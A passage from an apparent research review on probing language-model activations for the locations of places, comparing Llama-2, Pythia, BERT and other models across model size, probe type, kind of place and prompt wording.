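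The amount of text is a plausible explanation for the rest. A model has more chances to learn where a minor town is if its training text mentions the town fifty times instead of seven. But the two families differ in several other ways:

- **Content of the training text.** Pythia learned from The Pile, a public collection with large amounts of scientific papers and computer code. Meta has not published a full list of Llama-2's sources, but it reported giving extra weight to the most factual ones, which could help with geography even at an equal number of tokens.
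- **Tokenizer.** Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Pythia has about 50,000, so the two often split the same name differently.
- **Order of operations within a layer.** In Llama-2, the feed-forward network works on the stream after attention has added to it. In Pythia, the two run in parallel, so a layer's feed-forward network can't use what attention brings in at that layer. This might delay the joining of a name's tokens.
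- **Start of the input.** Barenholtz gave Llama-2 a marker for the beginning of the text before each name, following Gurnee and Tegmark, but gave Pythia the name alone.

Barenholtz notes that such comparisons can't separate the effects of corpus size, architecture and other differences between models. The tokenizer alone is unlikely to matter much, since probes on the two models' layer 0 activations score almost the same.

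Pythia's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. Probing these would show how accuracy changes with the number of training tokens while the architecture and the source of the text stay fixed. If R² were still rising steeply at 300 billion tokens, Gurnee and Tegmark's explanation would look much stronger. They also suggest studying checkpoints, but to find out whether a coherent map forms suddenly or gradually.

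Comparing the first Llama-7B with Llama-2-7B is another test that would take little compute. The two models have almost the same architecture and tokenizer, but Meta trained the first on fewer tokens, about 1 trillion. A difference in accuracy would suggest that the training text matters, but it wouldn't show whether the amount of text or the mix of sources was responsible, because Meta changed both. To separate the two completely, researchers would have to train identical models on different mixtures with the same number of tokens.

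Some evidence suggests that training can improve decoded coordinates without a change in model size. Chu and colleagues compared versions of the same models fine-tuned with and without explicit location information. Probe errors were smaller for the versions with that information in all three model families. The descriptions in this experiment came from the cities used in the fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much a broader training text would help with places around the world.

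### Encoders and multilingual models

Llama-2 and Pythia are decoders, which process each token using only that token and earlier ones. Encoders, such as Google's BERT, use the whole text to process each token, and they usually learn by filling in hidden words.

Researchers found signs of a size effect in encoders before anyone had probed a very large model. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard probed 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each city's name into three short sentences, such as "He lives in X", and averaged the activations from the last four layers. The table gives the average error in kilometres.

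| Model | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT-Large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |

The large versions have about three times as many parameters as the base versions, and their errors are 9–21% smaller. As a control, the researchers shuffled the coordinates among the cities, and the linear probe's error rose to about 7,000 km. So even GPT-2's activations contained useful information, though an error of 4,500 km often puts a city on the wrong continent. The researchers used a fixed penalty for the linear probe and did little tuning, so better-tuned probes might have been more accurate. Most of the models were no more accurate than static word vectors. It was reasonable in 2021 to describe the models' geographic knowledge as limited, but the larger versions were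 already more accurate.

Godey and colleagues later extended the comparison to many more models, using the World dataset. They tested the decoders GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, Llama-2 and the multilingual mGPT, and the encoders BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa-v3 and the multilingual XLM-R. They plotted the R² of each model's best layer against the model's number of parameters. Accuracy rose with size in both groups, and even very small models produced a rough but recognisable map.

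Encoders did about as well as decoders of similar size, so models can learn geographic information without being trained to predict the next word. BERT was the best encoder family. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched Pythia-1B, which is three times as large.

BERT did better than RoBERTa in Godey and colleagues' survey, although the two models have nearly the same architecture and RoBERTa's developers trained it on about ten times as much text. Liétard and colleagues found the same at both sizes with both kinds of probe. A likely reason is that Wikipedia supplied about three quarters of BERT's training words. Wikipedia has articles on almost every place in these datasets, and they usually give the location at the start. Wikipedia is a much smaller share of RoBERTa's training text. GPT-2's developers removed Wikipedia from its training text, and GPT-2 had the largest errors in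 2021. Neither study tested this explanation, but it suggests that the content of Llama-2's training text may matter as well as the amount.

Among the multilingual models, XLM-R scored below the other encoders, and mGPT scored slightly below Pythia models of the same size. Godey and colleagues find the XLM-R result interesting because text in many languages should cover more of the world. One possible reason for the result is that a multilingual model has to divide its capacity among many languages. Another is that the test uses English names and an English prompt.

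The other reason is that total parameter counts include token embeddings. XLM-R has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, and their embeddings make up most of the parameters in its base version. XLM-R-Base has layers the same size as those of RoBERTa-Base but more than twice as many parameters in total. On a plot of accuracy against total parameters, XLM-R would therefore look weak for its size even if it did as well as RoBERTa. Comparing models with equal layers, or testing place names in their local languages, would be fairer.

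### Uneven gains across countries

Godey and colleagues tested whether the gap in accuracy between continents narrows in larger Pythia models, whose world maps look better in the Southern Hemisphere. They averaged the squared error separately for each continent and country. Error fell on every continent as the models grew, but the gap did not shrink significantly.

They then measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If *N* countries have average errors *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

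Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of countries) / (N × sum of all xᵢ)

The coefficient is 0 when every country has the same error, and it approaches 1 when one country has all the error. It rose with model size across both countries and continents. Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models are more geographically biased.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal errors are in relative terms, so it can rise even when every country's error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared error of 100 in country A and 300 in country B, while a larger model has 20 and 120. The larger model is more accurate in both countries, and the gap between them halves from 200 to 100. But the Gini coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.36, because B's error is now six times A's instead of three times. Whether that counts as more bias depends on what someone needs from the model.

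Small samples could also raise the coefficient. Barenholtz's test set of 6,690 places covers 273 countries and territories, an average of about 25 each, and many have far fewer. As ordinary errors shrink, a few very large errors can dominate the average for a country with few places. This is less of a concern for the result across continents, where each average covers hundreds of places or more.

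To look for causes, Godey and colleagues correlated the error at each place with several other quantities. They counted exact matches of country names in 3.5 million samples from The Pile, Pythia's training text, and found 15 million. Places in countries with more mentions tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was mild and, in the smallest model, not statistically significant. A place's own population did not correlate with its error. Places further south had larger errors, although this pattern weakened as the models grew.

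A link between mentions and accuracy is plausible, but the count is a rough measure of how often a place is mentioned. Godey and colleagues counted mentions of countries instead of individual places because a place name like "Fully" is ambiguous. Some country names are ambiguous too, since Georgia is also a US state and Chad and Jordan are also first names. The count is also the same for every place in a country, so it can't explain why a capital might be easier to locate than a village.

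The probe may also contribute to the unevenness. Countries that appear often in English text tend to have more places in World, so the probe has more training examples there. The ridge penalty also pulls predictions towards the average position, so places far from that average tend to have larger errors. This may partly explain why Pythia-1B does poorly in Oceania, even though Oceania has more names in World than Africa. Islands near the 180° meridian also add to Oceania's error.

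These problems with the probe are similar at every model size, so they don't easily explain why inequality increases with model size. Fitting the probes on an equal number of places from each country would remove one of these problems and show how much inequality remains.

### Longer vectors

Larger models usually have longer activations, and Llama-2-70B's are twice as long as Llama-2-7B's. A larger model might therefore score higher only because its probe has more weights.

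To test whether larger models do better only because their activation vectors are longer, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself. This doubled the vector's length without adding information, and accuracy fell slightly in every model. They conclude that length alone doesn't explain the advantage of larger models.

The algebra of ridge regression shows that this test is weaker than it looks. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights on the two copies, the prediction is

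Aw₁ + Aw₂ = A(w₁ + w₂)

The prediction depends only on *w* = *w*₁ + *w*₂, the sum of the two copies' weights. For any given sum, the penalty λ(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²) is smallest when the copies share the weight equally, which makes it λ‖w‖²/2. Duplicating the vector is therefore equivalent to keeping the original and halving λ. Accuracy probably fell slightly because the halved penalty was a little too weak. Duplication adds no independent directions, so the test could not have shown a benefit from those that a larger model provides.

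Shortening the vectors is more informative. Barenholtz did this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept 300 directions for each model.

| R², latitude / longitude | Full activation | 300 components |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.78 |

The gap between the models is the same when their activation vectors are the same length, so Llama-2-7B's lead does not come from having longer vectors. Llama-2-7B also does much better than Pythia-6.9B, even though both models' activations have 4,096 numbers. BERT-Large ties with Pythia-1B, although its activations have 1,024 numbers, half as many as Pythia-1B's.

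All of these comparisons involve different families. The cleanest test of the objection would be to fit probes to the same number of components in every size of one family. Gurnee and Tegmark fit probes to varying numbers of components in each Llama-2 model, but they used the results to make another point. With few components, the probe already ranks places well from south to north and west to east, but it needs many more to reach a similarly high R². They suggest that the model represents position in its own coordinate system, which the probe must convert into degrees.

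Extra length may also be part of how a larger model stores finer detail, rather than only a statistical nuisance. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for text in which words for nearby places or dates occur together more often than words for distant ones. Under simple assumptions, each principal component of the word vectors then varies as a wave along the map or timeline. The first components are long waves that separate broad regions, and later ones are shorter waves that separate close neighbours. A linear probe adds the waves together to recover the position, so its error falls as it gets more of them.

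Karkada and colleagues confirmed this for words that name years. They also found that the error on test words rose sharply when the number of components reached the number of training words, which is the danger behind the objection. The World probes are less exposed to this danger because they have about 31,700 training places for at most 8,192 numbers.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Small models might encode as much geography as large ones, but in a form that a linear probe can't decode. The size curves would then exaggerate the effect of size. This can be checked for Llama-2, on which Gurnee and Tegmark also used a neural network probe. The table gives the change in R² when that probe replaces the linear one.

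| | World | USA | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +0.016 | +0.020 | −0.015 |
| Llama-2-13B | +0.020 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| Llama-2-70B | +0.015 | +0.005 | −0.047 |

On World, the neural network improves accuracy by about the same amount for all three models, so the gap between the smallest and the largest barely changes, from 0.030 with the linear probe to 0.029 with the neural network. The drops in accuracy on New York City probably come from overfitting, because the neural network has over a million weights even for the 7B model and is trained on fewer than 16,000 names.

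Gurnee and Tegmark describe the gains from using a neural network instead of a linear probe as minimal, but on World the gains from model size are also small. Llama-2-13B reaches 0.916 with the neural network, higher than the 0.911 that Llama-2-70B reaches with the linear probe. Comparing scores across studies is therefore risky when the probes differ, even if the studies use the same places.

The choice of probe also changes which map seems to gain most from size. USA gains most with the linear probe, but World gains just as much with the neural network. Between 7B and 70B, the neural network's unexplained variance falls by 28% on both maps and by 14% on New York City.

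The effect of probe type is less clear in models below 7 billion parameters. In the 2021 results above, the neural network had a larger error than the linear probe for all five models, but that study had only about 2,800 training cities, which may be too few for a neural network. Fitting both kinds of probe to every size of Pythia, with the World places, would show whether linear probes exaggerate how much accuracy improves with size among small models.

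### Newer models

The published size curves end at Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. Much of the probing research from 2026 still uses the same family. Barenholtz's largest model was Llama-2-7B, which he lists as a limitation. Garg worked mainly from the published Llama-2 scores. He refit one probe, for Llama-2-7B on New York City, and got 0.218, compared with the original 0.219.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) also used Llama-2-7B, with 17,381 places in the United States. Modell's method searches for any smooth function of position that a linear probe can predict from the activations, instead of fixing latitude and longitude as the targets. At layer 16 it found many such functions. After he rotated 32 of them into a simpler form, many were each concentrated on a single state.

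Modell's probe could measure the effect of model size in more detail than R² does. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that a model represents a place as a mixture of reference points at several scales, and that larger models add points and finer scales. If so, the number of functions the probe can recover should grow with model size, even where R² for latitude and longitude has almost stopped rising.

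The only result for Llama-3 is jacob_drori's informal reproduction, which has an average error of 535 miles. This can't be fairly compared with Barenholtz's median error of 758 km for Llama-2-7B, because a few large misses can make an average much higher than a median. A fair comparison would be a useful test of whether more training text helps, since Meta trained Llama-3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, over seven times as many as Llama-2.

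A bigger problem is that the test left out the 18% of places whose country the model got wrong, which probably have the largest errors. If their average error were 2,000 miles, for example, the average for the whole dataset would be about 790 miles. Leaving these places out would also distort comparisons between model sizes, because a larger model would get more countries right and so be tested on more of the difficult places. Comparing models only on places that all of them assign to the right country would avoid this.

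Chu and colleagues probed models from 2025 and 2026, but they used descriptions of locations within two cities. They compared model families and fine-tuning methods but didn't report how accuracy changes with model size.

Tests of newer models' answers give some idea of how size affects accuracy in models other than Llama-2. *GPSBench* (2026) gave coordinates to 14 models, mostly from 2025, and tested whether they could identify the place. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family.

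| Model | Country | Province | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.4 | 26.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.4 | 29.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.2 | 35.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.5 | 52.5 | 2.8 |

The share of wrong answers falls by two thirds for countries and by about a third for provinces from the smallest model to the largest, but hardly changes for cities. Some commercial models did much better on cities (16.8% for GPT-4.1 and 23.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), so Qwen3's low scores there do not reflect a general limit of language models.

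Accuracy here also varies by model family. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, identified the country 86.1% of the time, almost as often as a Qwen3 model ten times its size. The gap between Llama-2 and Pythia is similar, and neither comparison shows the cause.

These scores can't simply extend the probe curves, because a probe estimates coordinates from a place name, while *GPSBench* requires the model to name a place from its coordinates. A model could have accurate information about Lyon's position in its activations and still fail to recognise 45.76, 4.84 as Lyon. Running both tests on the same four Qwen3 models would show whether decoded coordinates improve along with the *GPSBench* answers.

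## Cities, landmarks, countries and other kinds of place

The World dataset mixes towns with lakes, islands, bridges and basilicas, and the scores so far pool them all. They therefore don't show whether a probe locates some kinds of place more accurately than others, or whether a probe trained on some kinds would work on a kind left out of its training. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this transfer directly. There is less evidence on accuracy by kind, and most of it is indirect.

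### How one probe could combine two maps

A probe that predicts latitude for both cities and lakes may be reading a different part of the activation in each case. Suppose a model encodes the latitude of cities along one direction, *u*, and the latitude of lakes along another, *v*, at right angles to the first. Let both directions have length 1, and let φ be a place's latitude relative to the average. A city's activation then contains φ*u* and a lake's contains φ*v*. A probe with the weights *u* + *v* is right about both:

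city: (u + v) · φu = φ

lake: (u + v) · φv = φ

On a random split, this probe would score as well as one that reads a single shared direction, even though the model would have two unrelated scales of latitude that only the probe would combine.

Training the probe without lakes and then testing it on them shows whether cities and lakes share a direction for latitude. If their directions, *u* for cities and *v* for lakes, are orthogonal, city activations don't vary along *v*, so the ridge penalty keeps the probe's weight there at zero and leaves only *u*. For any lake, *u* · φ*v* = 0, so the probe puts Lake Victoria and Lake Ladoga at the same average latitude. If the directions partly overlap, with cosine similarity 0.8, the probe puts the lakes in the right order but moves each one a fifth of the way towards the average. If cities and lakes share one direction, the probe should do about as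 well on lakes as on cities.

### Leaving out a whole kind of place

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all three sizes of Llama-2. They left out one kind of place at a time, trained the probe on the others and measured the proximity error on the missing kind. The table shows the average error on a kind of place when the training set includes it and when it does not.

| Proximity error, kind included → left out | World | USA | New York City |
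|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.120 → 0.151 | 0.206 → 0.262 | 0.313 → 0.367 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.117 → 0.147 | 0.197 → 0.259 | 0.310 → 0.377 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.113 → 0.147 | 0.173 → 0.203 | 0.266 → 0.322 |

Every error rises but stays below 0.5, the score for random guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the probes largely generalise across kinds of place. On World, the error also rises much less than it does when a country is left out.

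Random guessing is too easy a comparison, though. If cities and lakes had separate directions, the probe would put every lake near the centre of the map, which is better than guessing randomly because the centre is never on the opposite side of the map from the right answer. If places filled a circular map evenly and the probe located all other places perfectly, guessing the centre for each lake would give a proximity error of about 0.29.

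The 0.29 figure is only a rough guide, because real maps are not evenly filled circles. The World errors are about half of it, which is good evidence of transfer. On USA, Llama-2-70B's error of 0.203 is clearly below 0.29, but the two smaller models' errors are close to it, at about 0.26. All three New York City errors are above 0.29. A fixed guess would also score worse than 0.29 there, because the probe's predictions for other places are poor and bunch towards the centre. These errors therefore don't rule out transfer, but they are weak evidence for it.

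In the World test, Gurnee and Tegmark held out only kinds of place that make up a minority of the training data, so they never held out populated places, which are the majority of World. The result shows that a probe trained mostly on towns can locate other kinds of place, such as natural features and buildings, but not that a probe trained on lakes and buildings can locate towns.

A probe trained on cities could transfer to buildings more easily than the reverse, because a model might derive the location of St. Peter's Basilica from the fact that it is in Rome. The probe would then work on buildings even if the model had no separate information about where they are. Leaving out the towns would remove more than half of the training places, and the smaller training set would itself raise the error. Researchers could allow for this by comparing the result with that of a probe trained on a random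 sample of the same size, drawn from all kinds of place.

Even good transfer doesn't show what the kinds have in common. The model could represent Finnish lakes and Finnish towns with a shared feature for Finland instead of a scale of latitude. Their names also share a language, so a probe that used only spelling might transfer too. Running a spelling baseline like Garg's with one kind left out would show how much of the transfer comes from letters. Results for individual kinds would also help, but Gurnee and Tegmark publish only the averages. The postal codes in USA would be especially useful because they are strings of digits, so letter patterns learned from city names are little help in locating them.

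### Neurons that respond to every kind

The best of the "space neurons" described earlier also tracked location for every kind of place in the data. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by projecting the activations for all the places onto the neurons' weights and comparing the results with the true coordinates, separately for each kind.

This result addresses a weakness of the probe. A neuron with the weights *u* + *v* would also respond to both cities and lakes, but the model itself would be adding the two directions. The neuron's weights come from training on next-word prediction, without coordinates as targets. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore treat the accuracy of single neurons as a lower limit on how well a model represents location, and the accuracy of a trained probe as an approximate upper limit.

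The choice of neurons favours this result to some extent. Gurnee and Tegmark picked neurons that were similar to a probe trained on all kinds of place, so they were more likely to find neurons that respond to all kinds than neurons that respond only to lakes. Their search can't show how common each type of neuron is.

In their experiment on switching neurons off, the neuron that helped Llama-2-7B predict "Europe" did so in passages about both settlements and natural features such as Mount Etna, so the model was using it for both kinds of place. But the neuron may respond to a continent rather than a position. A neuron that was active for everything European would still track latitude and longitude fairly well for every kind of place.

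### Principal components that separate the kinds

The largest differences between activations reflect a place's type more than its location. When Gurnee and Tegmark applied principal component analysis, the first several components grouped the places by type, which they say is why a probe needs more than a few components to predict coordinates.

This is compatible with a shared map. An activation can contain one part for the kind of place and another for its position:

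activation = offset for the kind + latitude · u + longitude · v + everything else

Here *u* and *v* are directions for latitude and longitude that all kinds share. The offset can be large without affecting the coordinates if the probe's weights are at right angles to it. The regression can find such weights when the training set includes every kind, but if the set has no lakes, the probe may give some weight to the lakes' offset. This would move every lake's predicted location by the same distance in the same direction.

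Something similar happened when Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the release dates of songs, films and books. Leaving one kind out of the probe's training data raised Llama-2-70B's proximity error from 0.159 to 0.271. The predictions still had a high Spearman correlation with the true dates, so the probe mostly got the order right but the dates wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to the uneven spread of the kinds over time. For historical figures, the same model's error stayed at 0.149 when one kind was left out.

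The rise from 0.113 to 0.147 on World could also be partly due to a uniform shift. Spearman correlations for each missing kind would help to settle this, but Gurnee and Tegmark do not give them. This matters because a few lakes with known coordinates would be enough to correct a shift, while a probe that read the wrong direction would need retraining.

### Accuracy by kind

None of the main studies gives R² or median error by kind of place. Gurnee and Tegmark report only averages for the World dataset, Godey and colleagues break errors down by country and continent, and Barenholtz does not examine kinds of place.

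Two of Gurnee and Tegmark's averages suggest that the probe locates towns more accurately than other places. With a random split, Llama-2-70B's proximity error on World is 0.071 when they average over countries and 0.113 when they average over kinds of place. They attribute part of this gap to the absence of populated places from the second average. The gap does not measure the advantage for towns, however, because the two averages also weight places differently. The first, for example, counts Malta as heavily as the United States.

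The comparison of countries with cities is more direct, but it is from 2021 and covers only small models. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* used 249 countries and territories and 3,527 cities. The table gives the linear probe's average error and the percentage by which it is lower than that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. Word2Vec is a set of static word vectors.

| Model | Cities (km) | Countries (km) | Reduction, cities | Reduction, countries |
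|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 4,379 | 50% | 39% |
| BERT-Base | 3,780 | 4,944 | 45% | 39% |
| BERT-Large | 3,077 | 4,488 | 55% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 4,148 | 5,036 | 40% | 38% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 3,686 | 4,433 | 47% | 45% |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 5,658 | 36% | 35% |

The errors are 20–46% larger for countries than for large cities, even though texts mention Canada far more often than most Canadian cities. The difference is smaller in the last two columns, because countries are more spread out than large cities and the shuffled control does worse on them too. For GPT-2 and both sizes of RoBERTa, the remaining gap is only one or two percentage points.

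The task for countries was also harder, so these results don't show that the models had less information about where countries are. A probe had about 200 countries to learn from, compared with about 2,800 cities. A test city usually had other cities from its own country in the training set, while a test country could have only its neighbours. The target for a country was its geometric centre, which is often far from the places that texts about it mention. For example, the centre of Canada is about 2,000 km from Toronto.

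In another experiment from the same study, a small neural network used the models' activations for two countries to predict whether they share a border. It was right 81–87% of the time, compared with about 51% when the researchers shuffled the answers. This suggests that the activations contained a good deal of information about which countries are neighbours, even though the probes missed the countries' centres by thousands of kilometres.

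### Well-known and obscure places

The clearest published breakdown groups places by roughly how famous they are. Barenholtz took his static article vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which probably has no vector for an article that few others link to. Of the 6,690 test places, 5,995 had a vector and 695 did not. He trained each probe on all the training places and then scored the two groups separately. In the table, fastText and GloVe are static word vectors averaged over the words in a name.

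| R², latitude / longitude | With an article vector | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| fastText | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.28 |

For Llama-2-7B, the unexplained variance is nearly three times as large among places without a vector as among places with one. The World dataset leaves out places with little-read Wikipedia articles, so accuracy is probably even lower for an ordinary village.

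Fame may not explain the whole effect. The Wikipedia2Vec vectors date from April 2018, so a place could lack one because its article was created or renamed later. R² also depends on how spread out the places are, which Barenholtz does not report for the two groups. GloVe and fastText also do worse on the second group, although their only information about a particular place comes from the words in its name. So the names may be less informative, or the places may be in regions that are harder to predict.

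Population is a poor measure of how well known a place is, which may be why Godey and colleagues found it unrelated to error. A small town with a famous university may appear in far more text than an industrial city ten times its size in the same country, and lakes and cathedrals have no population. The link is stronger for countries, whose populations have a correlation of 0.52 with the number of times their names appear in the paper's sample of The Pile.

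### Why a breakdown by kind could mislead

Differences in fame would distort a simple comparison of towns, lakes and buildings. If the lakes in World were better known than the towns, a probe could do better on lakes for that reason alone. Leaving out places whose country the model gets wrong, as jacob_drori did, could also distort the comparison. If most of those places were minor buildings, buildings would look easier to locate than they are.

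Ambiguous names are also a problem, probably more for some kinds of place than others. Many cities have a City Hall or a St. Mary's Church, while "Caspian Sea" refers to one place. When two places have the same name and the prompt adds nothing else, the model produces the same activation for both, and no probe can tell them apart. Models also tend to assume that a name refers to the most famous place that has it. In one example from *GPSBench*, a model took "Rye" to be the English town when the question concerned Rye in Australia. When a question supplied coordinates and asked which of several cities with the same name was there, the 14 models averaged more than 95%, so they had enough information to separate the places when given more than a name.

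Barenholtz's results with static vectors give a rough upper limit on how much ambiguous names lower R². When he averaged Wikipedia2Vec's vectors for the words in each name, R² was 0.61 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude. When he used the vectors for the correct articles, which come from the same text, R² was 0.79 for both. Some of this gain comes from identifying which place the name refers to, and some from what Wikipedia says about the place.

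Some names also say where the place is, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Counties and small towns are more likely to need such a label than mountains or seas, so the probe may locate them more accurately because of the label rather than the model's knowledge of counties.

Finally, the kinds of place are unevenly distributed across the world. World, for example, contains many British railway stations. Their names often end in "station", so a probe can learn to associate "station" with Britain. This shortcut works on a random split, but the transfer test removes it by leaving structures out of the training set. The error on structures would therefore rise even if every kind of place shared the same directions.

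Uneven distribution can also make R² misleadingly low. Suppose a probe has a root-mean-square error of 4 degrees of latitude for both stations and lakes. If the stations are all in Britain and their latitudes have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, R² is 1 − 16/4 = −3. For lakes spread around the world, with a standard deviation of 24 degrees, it is 1 − 16/576 = 0.97. The probe is equally accurate on both, but a table of R² by kind would make it look as if the probe had failed completely on stations.

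Testing one kind of place in one country avoids much of this. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille probed Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on the 1,000 most populous municipalities of mainland France, using 100 to train each probe and 900 to test it. This suits their comparison of models, but it can't show whether the models locate French rivers or cathedrals equally well.

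To compare kinds of place fairly, researchers would have to match towns, natural features and structures by country and page views, exclude ambiguous names and names that include a region, and report errors in kilometres. Most of this would need no new data, because Gurnee and Tegmark kept details such as each place's country to allow finer breakdowns.

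## The effect of prompt wording and reading position

Researchers must choose what text to put around a place name before probing it, and this choice can affect accuracy. Barenholtz and jacob_drori gave the model the name alone, Godey and colleagues put it in a question, and De Sabbata and colleagues added the region. A question might lead the model to retrieve the place's location, while a region's name supplies part of the answer. Irrelevant text might interfere with retrieval, and an unusual spelling might keep the model from recognising the name.

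Gurnee and Tegmark tested a version of each change on Llama-2. They put any added text before the name and read the activation at the name's last token. They plotted the scores for all three model sizes without listing the numbers, so the last column gives their description of each effect.

| Change | What the model received | Does the added text vary between places? | Effect on R² |
|---|---|---|---|
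| None | A start-of-text marker, then the name | No added text | Baseline |
| Asking | "What is the latitude and longitude of", then the name | No | Little or none |
| Hinting | A question about where in the US, or in New York City, the place is | No | Little or none |
| Irrelevant text | Ten random tokens, then the name | Yes | Surprisingly large fall |
| Altered name | The name in capitals | No added text | Smaller fall |

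They used the hints only on the matching datasets, USA and New York City, and tested names in capital letters only on some datasets. Barenholtz later got almost the same score on World with the name alone, but did not repeat the other conditions. The evidence on wording therefore comes mainly from one experiment on one model family.

### The causal mask

A decoder's tokens can draw only on themselves and earlier tokens because of a rule called the causal mask. For token *i*, one attention unit computes

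output at token i = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over tokens j ≤ i

where *v*ⱼ is a vector computed from token *j*. The weights *a*ᵢⱼ add up to 1 and depend on how well token *i* matches token *j*:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), summed over tokens m ≤ i

Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are two more vectors computed from the tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The causal mask is the condition *j* ≤ *i*, which gives every later token a weight of zero. The mask applies at every layer, so later tokens cannot affect token *i* indirectly either.

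Godey and colleagues used the prompt "Where is X in the world?" In GPT-2 and Llama-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Paris" is the same whether the question ends "in the world?" or "in Texas?". In an encoder such as BERT, each token attends to the whole prompt, so "in Texas" could move the decoded position from France to Texas.

The encoders therefore had slightly more context than the decoders. This probably doesn't explain why BERT did so well, since "in the world?" is the same for every place and adds little to "Where is". RoBERTa had the same extra words and did worse than BERT.

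### Asking and hinting

The causal mask may also explain why asking for the coordinates makes so little difference. When a decoder processes "Lyon", the text that follows could be about the city's rivers, its football club or the train to Paris. Later tokens can use the activation at "Lyon" through attention, so training favours an activation that is useful for many continuations. Gurnee and Tegmark make this argument. If it is right, the model retrieves a place's location whether or not a question comes first.

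Asking may also have made little difference on World because accuracy had little room to rise. Llama-2-70B's R² there is already about 0.91. But asking made little difference on New York City too, where R² is only about 0.36. A more likely explanation there is that the model never learned where most of the buildings are, in which case no question could retrieve their positions.

The hints were meant to help with names that many places share, like "City Hall". Every name in a dataset got the same hint, so the hint contained no information about where in the country or city a place was. It could help only by identifying which City Hall the name referred to. Gurnee and Tegmark had already removed most duplicate names of cities and counties from the USA dataset, so fewer ambiguous names remained. In New York City, a hint could rule out churches in other cities but could not distinguish a church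 in Brooklyn from one with the same name in Queens.

A question about something other than location, such as "What is the population of", would be a stricter test of the argument about training. If the model recalls location by default, that question should not make the decoded coordinates less accurate either.

### Why random tokens might lower accuracy

Gurnee and Tegmark were surprised by how much the random tokens lowered accuracy, and they offer no explanation. The name's distance from the start of the text is unlikely to be the reason. The seven-word prompt "What is the latitude and longitude of" puts the name almost as far from the start as ten random tokens do, and it did not lower accuracy.

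The random tokens could disrupt how the model joins the name's own tokens, if it combines the last random token with the first part of the name. But this is probably not the main cause of the lower accuracy, because capitals break up the whole name and lowered accuracy less.

A third explanation, also untested, is noise. Gurnee and Tegmark drew a new set of ten tokens for each place. A fixed question has a similar effect on every name, and the probe can largely adjust for it. Ten different tokens affect each name differently, in a way that has nothing to do with where the place is. Suppose that this adds random variation to the decoded coordinates, with a variance equal to a fraction *f* of the variance of the original predictions. Even after the probe rescales its predictions, R² falls to

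R² with noise = original R² / (1 + f)

With an *f* of 0.1, an R² of 0.91 would fall to 0.83. The real loss would be smaller if the probe could give less weight to the noisiest directions.

Some of the tokens may also be misleading. Llama-2's vocabulary includes tokens from many languages, and a Russian token before "Odessa" could move the activation away from Odessa, Texas.

The problem could also be that the tokens before the name are meaningless. Llama-2's training text includes garbled web pages and lists of codes, in which a place's location rarely helps predict the next word. After ten meaningless tokens, the model may treat the name as more meaningless text and retrieve less information about the place.

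The experiment can't show whether the random tokens lowered accuracy because they varied between places or because they made no sense, since no other added text had either property. Two more conditions would separate these explanations, one with the same ten random tokens before every name and one with a different ordinary sentence before each name. A drop in accuracy only in the first would point to the lack of meaning, and a drop only in the second would point to the variation.

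The answer matters for using probes on real documents, where different words come before every place name. If variation is the cause, a probe will be less accurate on news articles or novels than on a list of names, but if nonsense is the cause, ordinary prose should barely reduce its accuracy.

### Names in capitals

Writing a name in all capitals lowers accuracy, but less than adding random tokens does. Gurnee and Tegmark also found this drop less surprising, because capitals probably interfere with how the model combines a name's tokens. "LOS ANGELES" generally splits into more and different tokens than "Los Angeles", and the model has seen that sequence less often in training.

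Busigin and Pinter's experiments with artificially split words support this explanation. Llama-2-7B recovered some words almost completely from unfamiliar pieces and others poorly. If it handles capitals in the same way, the average loss would obscure the difference between names that are barely affected and names that the model no longer recovers. The loss should also be greatest in early layers, since the model needs more layers to join extra pieces. For names that the model eventually recovers, the loss should disappear in later layers.

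### When the prompt names the region

De Sabbata and colleagues added a region to each place name, using provinces in Italy, states in the US and the four countries of the UK. The region helps distinguish places that share a name. There is a Liverpool in New York State and a Verona in New Jersey, for example, and Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo.

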